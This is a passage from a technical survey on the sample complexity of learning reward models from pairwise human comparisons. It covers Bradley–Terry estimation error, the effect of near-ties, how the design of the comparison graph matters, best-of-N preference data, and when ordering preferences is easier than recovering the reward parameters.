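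The theorem doesn't give values for its constants, but a formula by Emmanuel Candès and Pragya Sur gives the exact threshold when n and d are both large. For a finite estimate to exist, n/d must be above 2 when all options are equally good, and above about 4.5 when the typical gap is 4. At that gap, a linear reward with 2,048 features would need at least 9,300 comparisons. For sample sizes below the threshold, Chardon and colleagues show that if n is at most Bd/200, a finite estimate exists with probability at most exp(−√d)+6exp(−d/24). This bound is informative only for very large B, because when B is below 200 it covers only data with fewer comparisons than features, which are always separable.

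A strong signal makes the direction of θ* easier to estimate but its length harder to estimate. According to Chardon and colleagues, the error is of order √(d/(Bn)) in the direction and √(B³d/n) in the length. The large-sample approximation gives the following figures for ten features and 4,000 comparisons. "Equal gaps" is the example in which only one feature matters.

| Typical gap | Direction, Gaussian features | Length, Gaussian features | Direction, equal gaps | Length, equal gaps |
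|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.5° | 0.06 | 4.2° | 0.05 |
| 4 | 2.3° | 0.13 | 5.1° | 0.12 |
| 10 | 1.4° | 0.45 | usually no estimate | usually no estimate |

With Gaussian features, a reward model can still learn the ranking from lopsided judgements, because the direction of θ* determines which option of each pair is better. But lopsided judgements make the scale of θ* harder to estimate, which matters if developers later weigh the learned reward against something else, such as a penalty for changing the policy.

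### Why near-ties matter

The two designs in the table differ in how many nearly tied pairs they contain. With Gaussian features and a typical gap of 10, about 8% of pairs have a gap below 1, and these pairs provide nearly half of the information about the direction of θ*. The design with equal gaps has no such pairs.

Chardon and colleagues prove that without close calls, the number of comparisons needed can grow exponentially with the size of the weights. Suppose again that every feature differs by +1 or −1 at random and only the first one matters, with weight B. The worse option then wins with probability at most exp(−B), so with n ≤ 0.1·exp(B) comparisons there is at least a 90% chance that it never wins, in which case no finite estimate exists. For B=10, this holds for up to 2,200 comparisons.

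The result is different if the same features all have equal weight, B/√d. Their effects then often nearly cancel, which produces close calls, and the estimator behaves almost as it does with Gaussian features as long as B is at most of order √d. For larger B, the number of comparisons needed can again grow exponentially with B. If d is odd, the number of features favouring one option can't equal the number favouring the other, so every gap is at least B/√d, and at least 0.1·exp(B/√d) comparisons are needed for a finite estimate to be likely.

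In addition to close calls, Chardon and colleagues require that the features of the pairs with small gaps vary in every other direction. If all the close calls in a data set were between answers of equal length, for example, only the lopsided pairs could provide information about the weight on length. When both conditions hold and the features don't have heavy tails, the Gaussian results carry over with an additional factor of log⁴B in the sample size and in the risk. Distributions with a log-concave density satisfy the conditions for every θ*.

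Chardon and colleagues extend the theorem to labels that don't follow the Bradley–Terry model, with θ* redefined as the parameter with the smallest expected loss. Under the same conditions on the features, d+t becomes d+Bt in both the sample size and the risk. A strong signal therefore increases the number of comparisons needed for high confidence, but not the number needed per feature. They give an example with Gaussian features in which this increase is unavoidable.

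### Learning a good policy without learning the large gaps

A developer who wants a policy that gives good answers doesn't need to know whether a bad answer is worse by 10 or by 15. But every known guarantee for training a policy on comparisons collected during training used to require a number of comparisons that grew exponentially with the reward range. Xie and colleagues conjectured in 2024 that this might be unavoidable. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) refutes the conjecture with an algorithm that needs a number of comparisons that grows only polynomially with the range.

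They trace the problem to how answers are paired. In many methods, one answer in each pair comes from the current policy and the other from the reference policy, the model before preference training. Once the current policy is much better, its answers nearly always win. Suppose the reference answer has reward 0 and two new answers have rewards 8 and 9. The new answers beat the reference answer 99.97% and 99.99% of the time. Measuring the difference between them this way takes about 4,400 times as many comparisons as comparing them directly, where the better one wins 73% of the time.

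The SE-POPO algorithm trains a policy in rounds. In each round, one answer in each pair comes from the policy being trained and the other from a sampler, a policy that stays fixed until the round ends. The loss is the DPO loss plus a bonus for policies that might have a high win rate against the sampler, whereas earlier methods gave a bonus for possible high reward. The policy trained in one round becomes the sampler for the next.

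The proof rests on a lemma that converts win rates into rewards. Let y′ be the sampler's answer, y the trained policy's answer and y* the best possible answer. If the reward of y exceeds that of y′ by at most 1, then

r(y*) − r(y) ≤ 20R·(P(y* beats y′) − P(y beats y′)),

where R is the reward range. The condition means that y beats y′ at most 73% of the time. If y* is much better than y, it must therefore beat y′ noticeably more often, and comparisons can detect the difference. Without the condition, y and y* could both beat y′ almost always, and the factor would have to be exponential in R.

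At the start the sampler may be far worse than the best policy, so the condition may fail. But the best policy then beats the sampler almost every time, and a trained policy that nearly matches its win rate must be better than the sampler by at least a constant amount. Each round thus raises the sampler's reward by about 1 until, after roughly R rounds, its answers are close to the best ones for nearly all prompts. Chen and colleagues conclude that about

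dR⁷/ε²

comparisons, times logarithmic factors and the logarithm of the number of candidate reward functions, are enough for a policy whose average reward is within ε of the best. (The value that they print for the weight of the bonus is upside down. With its reciprocal, the proof gives the stated rate.)

This result is more useful in theory than for deciding how many comparisons to collect, because R⁷ is smaller than exp(R) only when the range R is above about 21. The theorem also assumes that the probability of winning is linear in known features, whereas the model used here assumes that the reward is linear and the probability is a logistic function of it. Chen and colleagues say that a more general complexity measure can replace this assumption.

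The guarantee is compatible with the exponential lower bounds for estimating θ* because it concerns the policy, not the parameters. SE-POPO never has to estimate how bad the worst answers are. When one option's reward is 10 higher than another's, a few comparisons are enough to choose the better option, but thousands may not be enough to estimate the gap.

In an experiment with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, Chen and colleagues trained with DPO in several rounds and varied only the opponent. A reward model judged the responses in place of raters. After three rounds, the policy that had competed against itself beat the original model 91.2% of the time and had an average reward of −0.02. The policy that had competed against the original model beat it 89.4% of the time, but its average reward was only −2.63. (The experiment's table swaps the two rewards, but the text and the main results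 support this order.) The win rates are close because both policies beat the weak original model nearly every time, which also makes that model of little use as an opponent for further training.

SE-POPO did only slightly better than DPO on new prompts of the kind used in training, with a win rate of 73.3% compared with DPO's 72.4%. On the benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0, which corrects for the length of the answers, SE-POPO scored 40.1 and DPO scored 36.1.

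## Which pairs must be compared for the parameters to be recovered?

The bounds so far limit the Σ-error. A reward model that will score pairs unlike those in the data also needs a small Euclidean error, and this depends on which pairs the raters saw. Let λmin be the smallest eigenvalue of Σ. Every vector v satisfies vᵀΣv ≥ λmin|v|², so

|θ̂−θ*| ≤ (Σ-error)/√λmin.

If λmin is 0.01, the Euclidean error can be ten times the Σ-error, and guaranteeing the same Euclidean accuracy takes a hundred times as many comparisons.

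Suppose answers that fulfil more requests are also longer, at a nearly constant rate of a hundred words per request. The difference vectors are x=(g, g+0.1h), where g and h are independent standard normal variables. Then

Σ = [[1, 1], [1, 1.01]],

with eigenvalues 2.005 and 0.005. Let θ*=(2,−1) again. With 1,000 comparisons, the large-sample approximation gives the sum of the two weights a standard error of 0.08, but the weight on length has a standard error of 0.70. The typical Σ-error is 0.11 and the typical Euclidean error is 0.99. About one such data set in 13 would give length a positive weight. The fitted model would still predict new pairs of the same kind well, but it could badly misjudge an answer that someone had padded with a hundred extra words.

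The inequality above is pessimistic when only a few directions are badly covered, because it allows for the whole error to lie in the worst one. When all gaps are close to zero, the large-sample approximation gives an expected squared Euclidean error of

(4/n)·(1/s_1 + … + 1/s_d),

where s_1, …, s_d are the eigenvalues of Σ. With nine eigenvalues of 1 and one of 0.01, the sum is 109, whereas d/λmin is 1,000.

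### Comparison graphs

When each of d options has its own parameter, Σ describes the comparison graph. Its diagonal entry for option j is the share of comparisons that involve j, and its entry for options j and k is minus the share that compare j with k. This matrix is the graph's Laplacian, with each edge weighted by its share of the comparisons. Multiplying out gives

vᵀΣv = Σ_edges (share of comparisons)·(v_j−v_k)².

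The result is zero whenever v has the same value for every option. For rewards that sum to zero, the second-smallest eigenvalue, λ₂, therefore replaces λmin.

Shah and colleagues prove that the maximum likelihood estimator's expected squared Euclidean error is at most of order d/(λ₂n). They also prove that no estimator can guarantee an error below the order of d²/n or 1/(λ₂n), whichever is larger. The constants depend on the link function and the reward range, and the lower bound again requires a large enough n.

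The d² comes from a lower bound that holds for every comparison graph. Every difference vector has squared length 2, so the eigenvalues of Σ add up to 2. One eigenvalue is zero, so the other d−1 average 2/(d−1), and their reciprocals add up to at least (d−1)²/2. The complete graph, in which raters compare every pair equally often, achieves this minimum because its non-zero eigenvalues are all equal.

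The next table shows these bounds and, for 100 options of nearly equal quality, how many comparisons give a typical error of 0.2 per option according to the large-sample approximation:

| Comparison graph | Squared error according to Shah and colleagues | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | order d²/n | 4,900 |
| Expander (four random partners per option) | order d²/n | about 7,500 |
| Star (one option against all others) | order d²/n | 9,700 |
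| Square grid | between d²/n and d³/n | 12,100 |
| Barbell (two complete halves, one link) | between d³/n and d⁴/n | 68,500 |
| Ring | between d³/n and d⁴/n | 83,300 |
| Chain | between d³/n and d⁴/n | 165,000 |

An expander is a sparse graph in which no large group of options is connected to the rest by only a few edges. Giving each option a few random partners usually produces one. With four partners each, 100 options form 200 pairs, whereas the complete graph has 4,950. Shah and colleagues therefore recommend sparse expanders when the number of comparisons is limited.

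Chains give poor estimates because errors accumulate along them. The estimated gap between the first and last of 100 options is the sum of 99 estimated gaps, each with its own error. In a barbell, the two halves can be compared only through the single link between them, which receives one comparison in 2,451.

The theorem does not determine whether the error for a chain grows like d³ or d⁴. The large-sample approximation gives d³, because the reciprocals of a chain's non-zero eigenvalues add up to about d³/6. Shah and colleagues conjecture that, for every graph, the sum of these reciprocals divided by n gives the right order for the error. They prove this for raters who report each gap as a number with Gaussian noise.

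These rankings of graphs assume that the gaps between options are small. In the earlier example of ten options, each has twice the worth of the one before. If raters compare every other option with the best one, forming a star, they need about 13 times as many comparisons to reach the same Euclidean error as if they compare only neighbours. The star is the better graph when the options are equal in quality, but in this example the best option beats the worst 99.8% of the time, so comparing those two provides almost no information.

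Shah and colleagues also simulated Thurstone raters on different graphs. They generated the true rewards in six ways, two of them designed to be as hard as possible for the complete graph and the star. They averaged 40 trials per point. The error was lowest for those two graphs and highest for the barbell and the chain. For the complete graph and the star, the error stayed proportional to d²/n, with a factor between 0 and 9. For nearly tied options, the large-sample approximation gives a factor of about 0.8 for the complete graph and 1.6 for the star.

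They then tested five graphs on Mechanical Turk, with workers comparing areas of circles, people's ages in photographs and distances between cities. For each task, the researchers randomly assigned 140 workers to the graphs, and each fit used five workers' answers. The complete graph did best and the chain worst, as the theory predicts. The researchers warn that real answers may not follow the assumed model, which could change the ranking of the graphs.

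### Margin and connectivity

The smallest eigenvalue treats all directions in feature space alike, but a developer may care about some much more than others. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* replaces the eigenvalue with a comparison between the training pairs and the pairs on which the reward model will be used.

Let C be the covariance of the features among answers to the same prompt in the test distribution. For a linear reward, the connectivity λ_conn is the smallest value of

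vᵀΣv / vᵀCv

over all directions v. The numerator is the mean squared change in the training gaps when θ moves by v, and the denominator is the variance of the change in the test rewards. If the training pairs resemble test pairs, λ_conn is 2, because the difference between two independent draws has twice the variance of one. In the example with correlated features, suppose the lengths and request counts of test answers vary independently, each with variance ½. Then λ_conn is only 0.01.

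For d separate options and a uniform test distribution, λ_conn equals d·λ₂. With 100 options, λ_conn is 2.02 for the complete graph and 0.001 for a chain. The general definition replaces v with the difference between any two allowed reward functions, so it also covers neural networks.

The other quantity is the margin, the absolute value of the true reward gap in a test pair. An estimate orders the pair correctly whenever its error in the reward gap is smaller than the margin.

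The paper's bound on the estimation error assumes that the true reward is among the allowed functions and that the n training pairs are independent draws. With probability at least 1−δ, the mean squared error in the predicted gaps of test pairs is then at most a constant times

(1/(γλ_conn))·(R_n + M√(log(2/δ)/n)).

Here M is the largest possible loss on one comparison, and R_n is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the allowed functions can fit random labels on n pairs. For linear rewards of bounded length, R_n shrinks like √(1/n). The bound on the squared error therefore also shrinks like √(1/n), whereas the earlier bounds shrink like 1/n. As a result, halving the unsquared error takes 16 times as many comparisons instead of four times as many. The rate is slower because the proof has to work for any class of functions.

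A further theorem turns this bound into a statement about ordering. For every threshold k > 0, the share of test pairs that the estimate orders correctly is at least

P(margin ≥ k) − D·(R_n + M√(log(2/δ)/n))/(k²λ_conn),

where the constant D includes 1/γ. The argument is short. If the mean squared error is e², at most a fraction e²/k² of the pairs can have an error above k, and the rest are in the right order if their margin is at least k.

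Larger margins help only as long as the labels don't become too lopsided. Multiplying all rewards by a constant increases the margins in the formula, but it also increases the reward range, and 1/γ grows exponentially with the range.

In simulations with 16 options, the researchers varied how strongly the rejected options leaned towards high or low rewards. A strong lean either way gave low connectivity and poor accuracy. High connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy. This is expected because connectivity describes the worst direction.

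They also trained linear reward models on frozen features from the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 10,000 pairs from each of four public preference data sets. All four models then had to order the same test pairs from UltraFeedback, a general-purpose data set, with labels from another reward model:

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 0.00033 | 74.0% |
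| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.00009 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 0.00151 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 0.00090 | 82.2% |

The researchers conclude that a good reward model needs both large margins and high connectivity, because SHP beats the two safety-oriented data sets despite its smaller margins, and UltraFeedback beats SHP despite lower connectivity. Four data sets are weak evidence for a theory with two explanatory variables. HH-RLHF has almost four times the connectivity of PKU-SafeRLHF and a slightly larger margin, but no better accuracy. Oddly, SHP also covers the UltraFeedback test pairs better than UltraFeedback's own training pairs do. This may be because connectivity rises with the length of the difference vectors, so pairs of very dissimilar answers can score higher than pairs that match the test data.

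### Best-of-N data

Many developers build preference pairs by best-of-N sampling. A language model writes N answers to a prompt, a judge picks the best, and the developer pairs it with either the worst answer or a random one of the others. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) study what a Bradley–Terry model learns from such pairs.

Their main analysis concerns a simpler version, in which the rejected answer is a fresh draw from the language model. The chosen and rejected answers are then independent, and the data follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. The reward is the logarithm of how much more often an answer appears as the chosen one than as the rejected one. Let q(y) be the share of the language model's answers that are no better than y. If no single answer is common, the learned gap between two answers is

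(N−1)·log(q(y)/q(y′)).

For answers at the 90th and 50th percentiles, this is 0.59 for N=2, 1.8 for N=4 and 8.8 for N=16. The learned reward ranks answers correctly, but it depends only on their percentiles and on N. Best-of-N data therefore can't recover θ* with any number of pairs.

In the versions that developers use, the chosen answer is always at least as good as the rejected one. The labels then contain no errors, so a finite estimate may not exist unless the rewards are bounded. If they are bounded, then as N grows the fitted reward approaches that of the corresponding version with independent draws.

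Pukdee and colleagues describe a trade-off in choosing N, since a larger N increases the margins but lowers the connectivity of the comparison graph. As N grows, nearly every pair contains one of the best answers, and the graph approaches a star. If the rejected answer is the worst of N, the graph approaches a single edge between the best and worst answers. Their lower bound on the connectivity of the star-like graph shrinks exponentially with N.

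That lower bound is far too pessimistic. Let h be the difference between two reward functions. On a pair of a best-of-N answer y⁺ and an independent draw, the mean squared disagreement about the gap is

Var(h) + E[(h(y⁺) − mean of h)²],

where the variance and the mean are over the language model's answers. The first term does not depend on N, and at N=1 the two terms are equal. Connectivity can therefore fall to half its value at N=1, but no further. This agrees with the result that stars are nearly as good as complete graphs. Their upper bound also allows for it, since it contains a term that stays constant as N grows.

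Large N is still a problem in this version, mostly because of lopsided labels. At a gap of 8.8, a comparison adds only 0.00015 to the curvature. The accuracy theorem by Pukdee and colleagues assumes all rewards stay below a fixed bound, but the learned gaps grow in proportion to N, so the bound has to grow too, and the theorem's constant grows exponentially. When the rejected answer is the worst of N, connectivity does collapse.

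In their simulations with independent rejected answers, large N gave better accuracy when there were few pairs. From 8,192 pairs onwards, N=2 was at least as accurate, and with 131,072 pairs it was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than N=8. With real prompts from UltraFeedback, small N eventually matched large N but never beat it. On those prompts, 2,048 pairs with N=16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with N=2, although N=16 required the language model to write twice as many answers.

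Pukdee and colleagues recommend a large N when labels are scarce and a small N when generating answers is the bottleneck. The first half of this advice depends on how much work a label takes. A knockout tournament needs N−1 comparisons to find the best of N answers. The paper puts this at about log₂N, which is the number of rounds. If raters judge two answers at a time, the 2,048 pairs with N=16 require 30,720 comparisons, almost four times the 8,192 needed for the 8,192 pairs with N=2. A large N reduces labeling work only if a judge can pick the best of many answers at a glance, as may be possible with images.

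The developer can also change which answers the language model produces. The learned gap between two answers grows when more candidates fall between them in quality. In an experiment with safety data and N=4, sampling more low-scoring answers improved the reward model, while sampling more high-scoring ones made it substantially worse. The researchers attribute this to mediocre answers, which lie between harmful and acceptable ones and so help to separate them.

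### What the proofs assume about sampling

The error bounds by Shah and colleagues and by Zhu and colleagues treat the pairs as given and assume that the labels are independent once the pairs are known. The pairs can be fixed in advance or random, but they cannot be chosen based on the labels. A bound on the Σ-error also applies to new pairs only if they resemble the training pairs or if a factor such as the connectivity corrects for the difference.

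Cleaning the data can break the second assumption. Suppose two raters judge every pair and the developer keeps only the pairs on which they agree. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first option then wins a surviving pair with probability

F(t)²/(F(t)² + F(−t)²) = 1/(1+exp(−2t)).

This is the Bradley–Terry model again with every reward gap doubled, so the fit converges to 2θ*. The ranking is right but the scale is wrong, and the error cannot be detected from the surviving labels.

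### Items that appear in many pairs

Raters often see the same answer in many comparisons. A thousand answers can form 499,500 pairs, but these pairs vary far less than the same number of pairs of fresh answers. With 2,048 features, the difference vectors of a thousand answers span at most 999 dimensions, so Σ has at least 1,049 zero eigenvalues.

When the pairs are given, this reuse does not invalidate the bound on the Σ-error of maximum likelihood, because the labels can still be independent. Reuse does matter for proofs that treat the difference vectors as independent draws, for example to show that Σ is close to its expected value. *On the Sample Complexity of Rank Regression from Pairwise Comparisons* (Kadıoğlu, Tian and colleagues, 2021) points out that two earlier sample-size guarantees for linear rewards hold only if each item appears in a single pair.

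They prove a guarantee that allows reuse. Their estimator averages the difference vectors, each pointing from loser to winner, and multiplies the result by the inverse of the estimated feature covariance. If the features are Gaussian, the average is proportional to θ* for any smooth link function, so the method recovers the direction of θ* but not its length. Suppose raters compare random pairs from a collection of m items, and let λ be the smallest eigenvalue of the feature covariance. For an error of ε, it is enough to have about d/(ε²λ) items, up to logarithmic factors, and

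n of order d·m·log³m/(ε²λ)

comparisons. With the smallest allowed m and λ=1, this is about d²/ε⁴, whereas the bounds for maximum likelihood with a well-covered feature space give d/ε².

The dependence on m is probably an artefact of the proof, as there is no obvious reason why more items should require more comparisons. Kadıoğlu and colleagues also suspect that the bound can be improved. In their simulations with 2,500 items, the error hardly fell after about 20,000 comparisons (m·log m), whether 0, 20 or 40% of the labels were wrong. At that point, the estimator is limited because the features of 2,500 items are an imperfect sample from a Gaussian distribution. Maximum likelihood has no such limit if the model is correct and Σ is invertible, because repeated pairs receive new labels.

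### Rankings split into pairs

The other common source of dependence is splitting a ranking of K answers into K(K−1)/2 pairs, as the InstructGPT team did. If the answers are equally good, learning that A beat B raises the probability that A also beat C from ½ to ⅔.

Zhu and colleagues deal with this by treating each ranking as one independent observation, so n in their bound for split rankings is the number of rankings, not pairs. The data covariance Σ is the average of xxᵀ over all the pairs in all the rankings. Their bound for fitting whole rankings has the additional factor of K² and uses exp(−4LB) in place of γ, the curvature constant for a reward range of 2LB. For K=9 and L=B=1, and ignoring the λ terms, this makes the bound more than 400 times as large, although fitting whole rankings was more accurate in their simulations. The bounds therefore don't help in choosing between the two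 methods.

Shah and colleagues consider raters who pick only their favourite of K options. For separate options, the best achievable squared error remains of order d²/n, and K affects only the constant. They therefore recommend spreading the choices evenly over all sets of K options.

Splitting still gives a sound estimate, but software that treats the pairs as independent will overstate its precision. For answers of nearly equal quality with independently drawn features, the true variance of the estimate is (K+1)/3 times what such software reports. With K=4, a nominal 95% confidence interval contains the true value only 87% of the time, and with K=9 only 72%. The large-sample formula by Zhu and colleagues corrects this. It replaces the usual covariance, the inverse Hessian divided by n, with

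(1/n)·H⁻¹VH⁻¹,

where H is the Hessian of the split loss at θ* and V is the covariance of one whole ranking's contribution to the gradient. A developer can estimate V from the data by adding up the gradient over all the pairs in each ranking before computing the covariance.

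## Is predicting preferences easier than recovering the reward parameters?

A reward model can order every pair correctly and still have the wrong parameters, as the estimate (4,−2) does when the true parameter is (2,−1). Predicting which option is better might therefore take fewer comparisons than recovering θ*. Ge and colleagues study when either is possible if nothing is known about which pairs the raters see. The answer depends largely on how the noise behaves when two options are almost equally good.

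### One guarantee for every distribution of pairs

Their definition adapts probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, a standard framework in learning theory. Training and test pairs are drawn independently from the same unknown distribution. Linear rewards are learnable if there is an algorithm and a number n(ε,δ) such that, with at least n(ε,δ) comparisons, the algorithm's error is at most ε with probability at least 1−δ. The same n(ε,δ) must work for every distribution of pairs. Learning is efficient if n(ε,δ) is polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and d.

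Ge and colleagues apply this definition to the ordering error (the share of new pairs ordered wrongly) and the parameter error (the squared Euclidean error). The weights are again non-negative and sum to 1, which fixes the scale.

### Without noise, ordering is easy

A rater who never errs prefers the first option exactly when θ*·x is positive, where x is the pair's difference vector. The vectors that satisfy this condition form a halfspace, the region on one side of a plane through the origin, so learning to order pairs is the same as learning a halfspace from labelled points.

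Any parameter that agrees with all the labels is a reasonable estimate. A parameter that misorders 5% of pairs agrees with 200 random comparisons with probability 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 1 in 28,500. There are infinitely many parameters, but they can label n given points in only about (n/d)^d different ways, so a moderate number of comparisons rules out all the bad ones. Ge and colleagues put this number at the order of

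(d + log(1/δ))/ε.

The cited 1989 result has an extra factor of log(1/ε) next to d. *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) proved the bound without this factor for the support vector machine, which picks the separating plane farthest from the nearest data point. The theorem has to exclude exact ties because the definition treats them as coin flips, which no estimate can predict. Halving the ordering error takes twice as many comparisons, whereas halving the Σ-error of a noisy fit takes four times as many.

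### With noise, near-ties rule out a general guarantee

Ge and colleagues then prove that efficient learning is impossible for any link function that is continuous at zero, which includes the Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models. Continuity means the better option's chance of winning approaches ½ as the reward gap shrinks. Their construction puts the whole distribution on one nearly tied pair, so the ordering error is either 0 or 1, and the learner must determine which option is better from labels that are almost coin flips.

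Suppose the better option wins with probability ½+t. After n comparisons, its lead is 2tn on average, with a standard deviation of about √n. The lead exceeds the noise only once n reaches the order of 1/t². The proof's lower bound of 1/t is valid but much too low. For ε=0.1, Ge and colleagues choose t=exp(−10), so 1/t is about 22,000 and 1/t² is about 485 million.

In the running example, each hundred words costs an answer 1 unit of reward. If two answers differ only in length, the number of comparisons after which a majority vote picks the better one with 95% probability is:

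| Difference in length | Reward gap | Shorter answer wins | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 words | 1.5 | 82% | 5 |
| 40 words | 0.4 | 60% | about 70 |
| 4 words | 0.04 | 51% | 6,800 |
| 1 word | 0.01 | 50.2% | 108,000 |

No method can do much better than a majority vote. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, proves that under the logistic link it takes at least 3.2/g² comparisons to tell a gap of g from a gap of −g with at most a 5% chance of error. For a gap of 0.04, that is about 2,000 comparisons.

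The construction proves more than the theorem states, because it shows that linear rewards are not learnable in this sense even inefficiently. For any proposed number of labels n(ε,δ), there is a pair with a gap so small that that many labels don't reveal its sign.

The link function must be continuous at zero. If every label flips with probability 18%, the link jumps from 0.18 to 0.82 at zero, and a near-tie is as easy to order as any other pair. Polynomial-time algorithms for halfspaces with this kind of noise have existed since the 1990s.

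### Why the √(d/n) bound survives

The bound on the Σ-error seems to contradict this, because it holds for any set of pairs and shrinks like √(d/n). But the two results measure different things. If θ̂ misorders a pair, the predicted gap and the true gap have opposite signs, so the error in the predicted gap is at least as large as the true gap. The true gap is also the reward that someone loses by choosing the wrong option. Averaging over the compared pairs gives

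average reward lost ≤ average |(θ̂−θ*)·x| ≤ Σ-error.

A small Σ-error therefore guarantees that following the estimate loses little reward, however many near-ties there are, though the estimate may still order the near-ties incorrectly.

For the pair that differs by four words, an estimate of (2,1) when θ*=(2,−1) has the wrong sign on length and misorders every pair in the data. Its Σ-error is only 0.08, and each mistake loses 0.04 units of reward. After 6,800 comparisons, the maximum likelihood estimator has a typical Σ-error of 0.024, which is just small enough to determine the sign of a gap of 0.04.

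Alovisetti, Mussi and Metelli (2026), in *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models*, include this tolerance in their definition of accuracy. For a fixed set of items, a ranking is ε-accurate if it misorders only pairs whose rewards differ by less than ε. Raters rank the whole set each time, and the noise in each item's perceived reward has variance at most V. About V/ε² rankings are enough for small ε, up to logarithmic factors, and some problems require that many.

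Their algorithm takes V as an input and assumes log-concave noise, but it doesn't require the link. It counts how often one item ranks above another, and relies on a small gap of ε raising the better item's chance of winning to at least ½ + ε/(2√(6V)). For Bradley–Terry noise, this guarantees a margin of 0.16ε above ½, while the true margin is 0.25ε, so the algorithm needs roughly 2.5 times as many rankings as it would if the link were known. If raters name only their favourite, the required number rises to about V/(pε²), where p is the probability that the least popular item wins.

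### When near-ties are rare

Ge and colleagues recover a positive result for the ordering error by restricting how many near-ties the distribution can contain. The Tsybakov noise condition, which they use for this, limits the share of pairs whose labels are almost coin flips. If η(x) is the probability that a rater picks the worse option, the condition is

P(η(x) ≥ ½−t) ≤ A·t^(α/(1−α)) for every t between 0 and ½,

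with constants A > 0 and 0 ≤ α < 1. At α=0 it excludes nothing once A is at least 1. At α=½ the share of pairs within t of a coin flip is at most proportional to t, and larger values of α make near-ties rarer still.

They also require the difference vectors to be well-behaved, meaning that their projection onto any three-dimensional subspace has a density that is at most U everywhere and at least L within a distance R of the origin, for some constants U, L and R. The tails must also shrink at least exponentially. The upper bound keeps the pairs from concentrating near a tie, and the lower bound ensures that each direction is tested by some pairs. All log-concave distributions with mean zero and identity covariance qualify, including the standard Gaussian.

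Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2020), in *A Polynomial Time Algorithm for Learning Halfspaces with Tsybakov Noise*, prove that under these two conditions about

(d/ε)^(O(1/α))

comparisons are enough for an ordering error of ε, with the other constants held fixed. Their algorithm runs in polynomial time and doesn't need to know the link. An adversary may even choose the flip probabilities, as long as they satisfy the condition. Some dependence on 1/ε^(1/α) is unavoidable for any method.

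To apply this theorem, Ge and colleagues have to show that standard noise models satisfy the Tsybakov condition when the difference vectors are well-behaved. A flip probability of ½−t corresponds to a reward gap of size |F⁻¹(½−t)|, so this size must shrink quickly with t. For the Bradley–Terry model it is

log((½+t)/(½−t)) ≈ 4t,

and at most 4.4t for t up to ¼. Only pairs with small gaps therefore have labels close to coin flips, as required.

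The published argument bounds F⁻¹(p) when it should bound |F⁻¹(p)|. It requires a polynomial upper bound on F⁻¹(p) for p up to ½, and shows that the logistic link satisfies F⁻¹(p) ≤ 4p−2. But F⁻¹(p) is negative below ½, so zero is an upper bound for every link and the condition excludes nothing. With p=½−t, the inequality means that the gap has size at least 4t, but the proof needs an upper bound on that size. The condition should be that |F⁻¹(½−t)| is at most a constant times some positive power of t. Every link with a positive slope at zero meets this condition, so the theorem holds for the Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models. The theorem fails for a link so flat at zero that a gap of g raises the better option's chance of winning above ½ by only exp(−1/g).

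The proof's bound on the share of pairs with a gap below h also needs a repair. It includes the term exp(1−h/β), where β describes the tails, and this term doesn't vanish as h shrinks. The term appears because the proof also cuts off the other two coordinates of the three-dimensional projection at h. Cutting them off at β·log(1/h) instead gives a bound of order h·log²(1/h), which is enough for any α below ½.

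*On the sample complexity of parameter estimation in logistic regression* (Hsu and Mazumdar, 2023) states that, for Gaussian difference vectors, the Bradley–Terry model satisfies the condition with α=½ and A proportional to 1/B, where B is the typical gap. For example, when B=2, about 8% of pairs are so close that the better option wins less than 55% of the time.

Hsu and Mazumdar also find how many comparisons it takes to estimate the direction of θ* to within ε. Up to logarithmic factors, the order is

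- d/(B²ε²) if B is below about 1,
- d/(Bε²) if B is between about 1 and 1/ε,
- d/ε if B is larger still.

For Gaussian difference vectors, predicting the order is as hard as recovering the direction, because the ordering error is the angle between θ̂ and θ* divided by 180°. These rates therefore apply to both. With ten features and 4,000 comparisons, the earlier angles of 3.5° at B=2 and 1.4° at B=10 correspond to misordering 1.9% and 0.8% of pairs. The rates are more informative than the exponent O(1/α), which doesn't specify the power of d or 1/ε.

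Margin conditions can improve guarantees about reward as well as order. In *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025) impose a Tsybakov-type condition on comparisons between the best answer and each alternative. They show that the reward lost by choosing the answer with the highest estimated reward is at most a constant times the mean squared error raised to the power 1/(3−2α). This exponent rises from 1/3 without a margin condition (α = 0) to 1 when there are no near-ties (α = 1). But the argument above, which compares the reward lost with the error in the predicted gap, gives an exponent of ½ without a margin condition. The theorem improves on that only when α is above ½, so it doesn't help in the Gaussian case.

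### Agreement with labels is another measure again

Misordering a pair with reward gap g raises the expected disagreement with raters by 2F(g)−1, which is 0.64 for a gap of 1.5 and 0.02 for a gap of 0.04. Mistakes on near-ties therefore barely lower held-out accuracy.

How close a method gets to the best possible accuracy also matters. Diakonikolas and colleagues point out that a label error within a constant factor of the minimum isn't enough to identify the true halfspace. For example, if every reward gap is 1.5, an estimate with twice the true reward's label error can misorder about 29% of pairs.

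### Without noise, the parameters may be unrecoverable

Ge and colleagues prove that the parameters can't always be recovered, even from noiseless comparisons. Suppose one option in each pair is better on every feature. Since the weights are non-negative, an error-free rater always picks that option, whatever the weights are. The labels are therefore the same for θ*=(1,0) and θ*=(0,1). These are √2 apart, so any estimate is at least √2/2 (about 0.71) away from one of them, no matter how many such comparisons it uses.

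The theorem is stated for every ε and δ below 1, but the proof covers only values below ½. With two features, always guessing (½,½) gives a squared error of at most ½ without any data.

Predicting the order of these pairs is trivial, because every allowed parameter orders them correctly. This is the clearest case in which prediction is easier than recovery, but it depends on the choice of pairs. If the difference vectors are Gaussian, error-free labels determine the direction of θ* at the fast rate d/ε.

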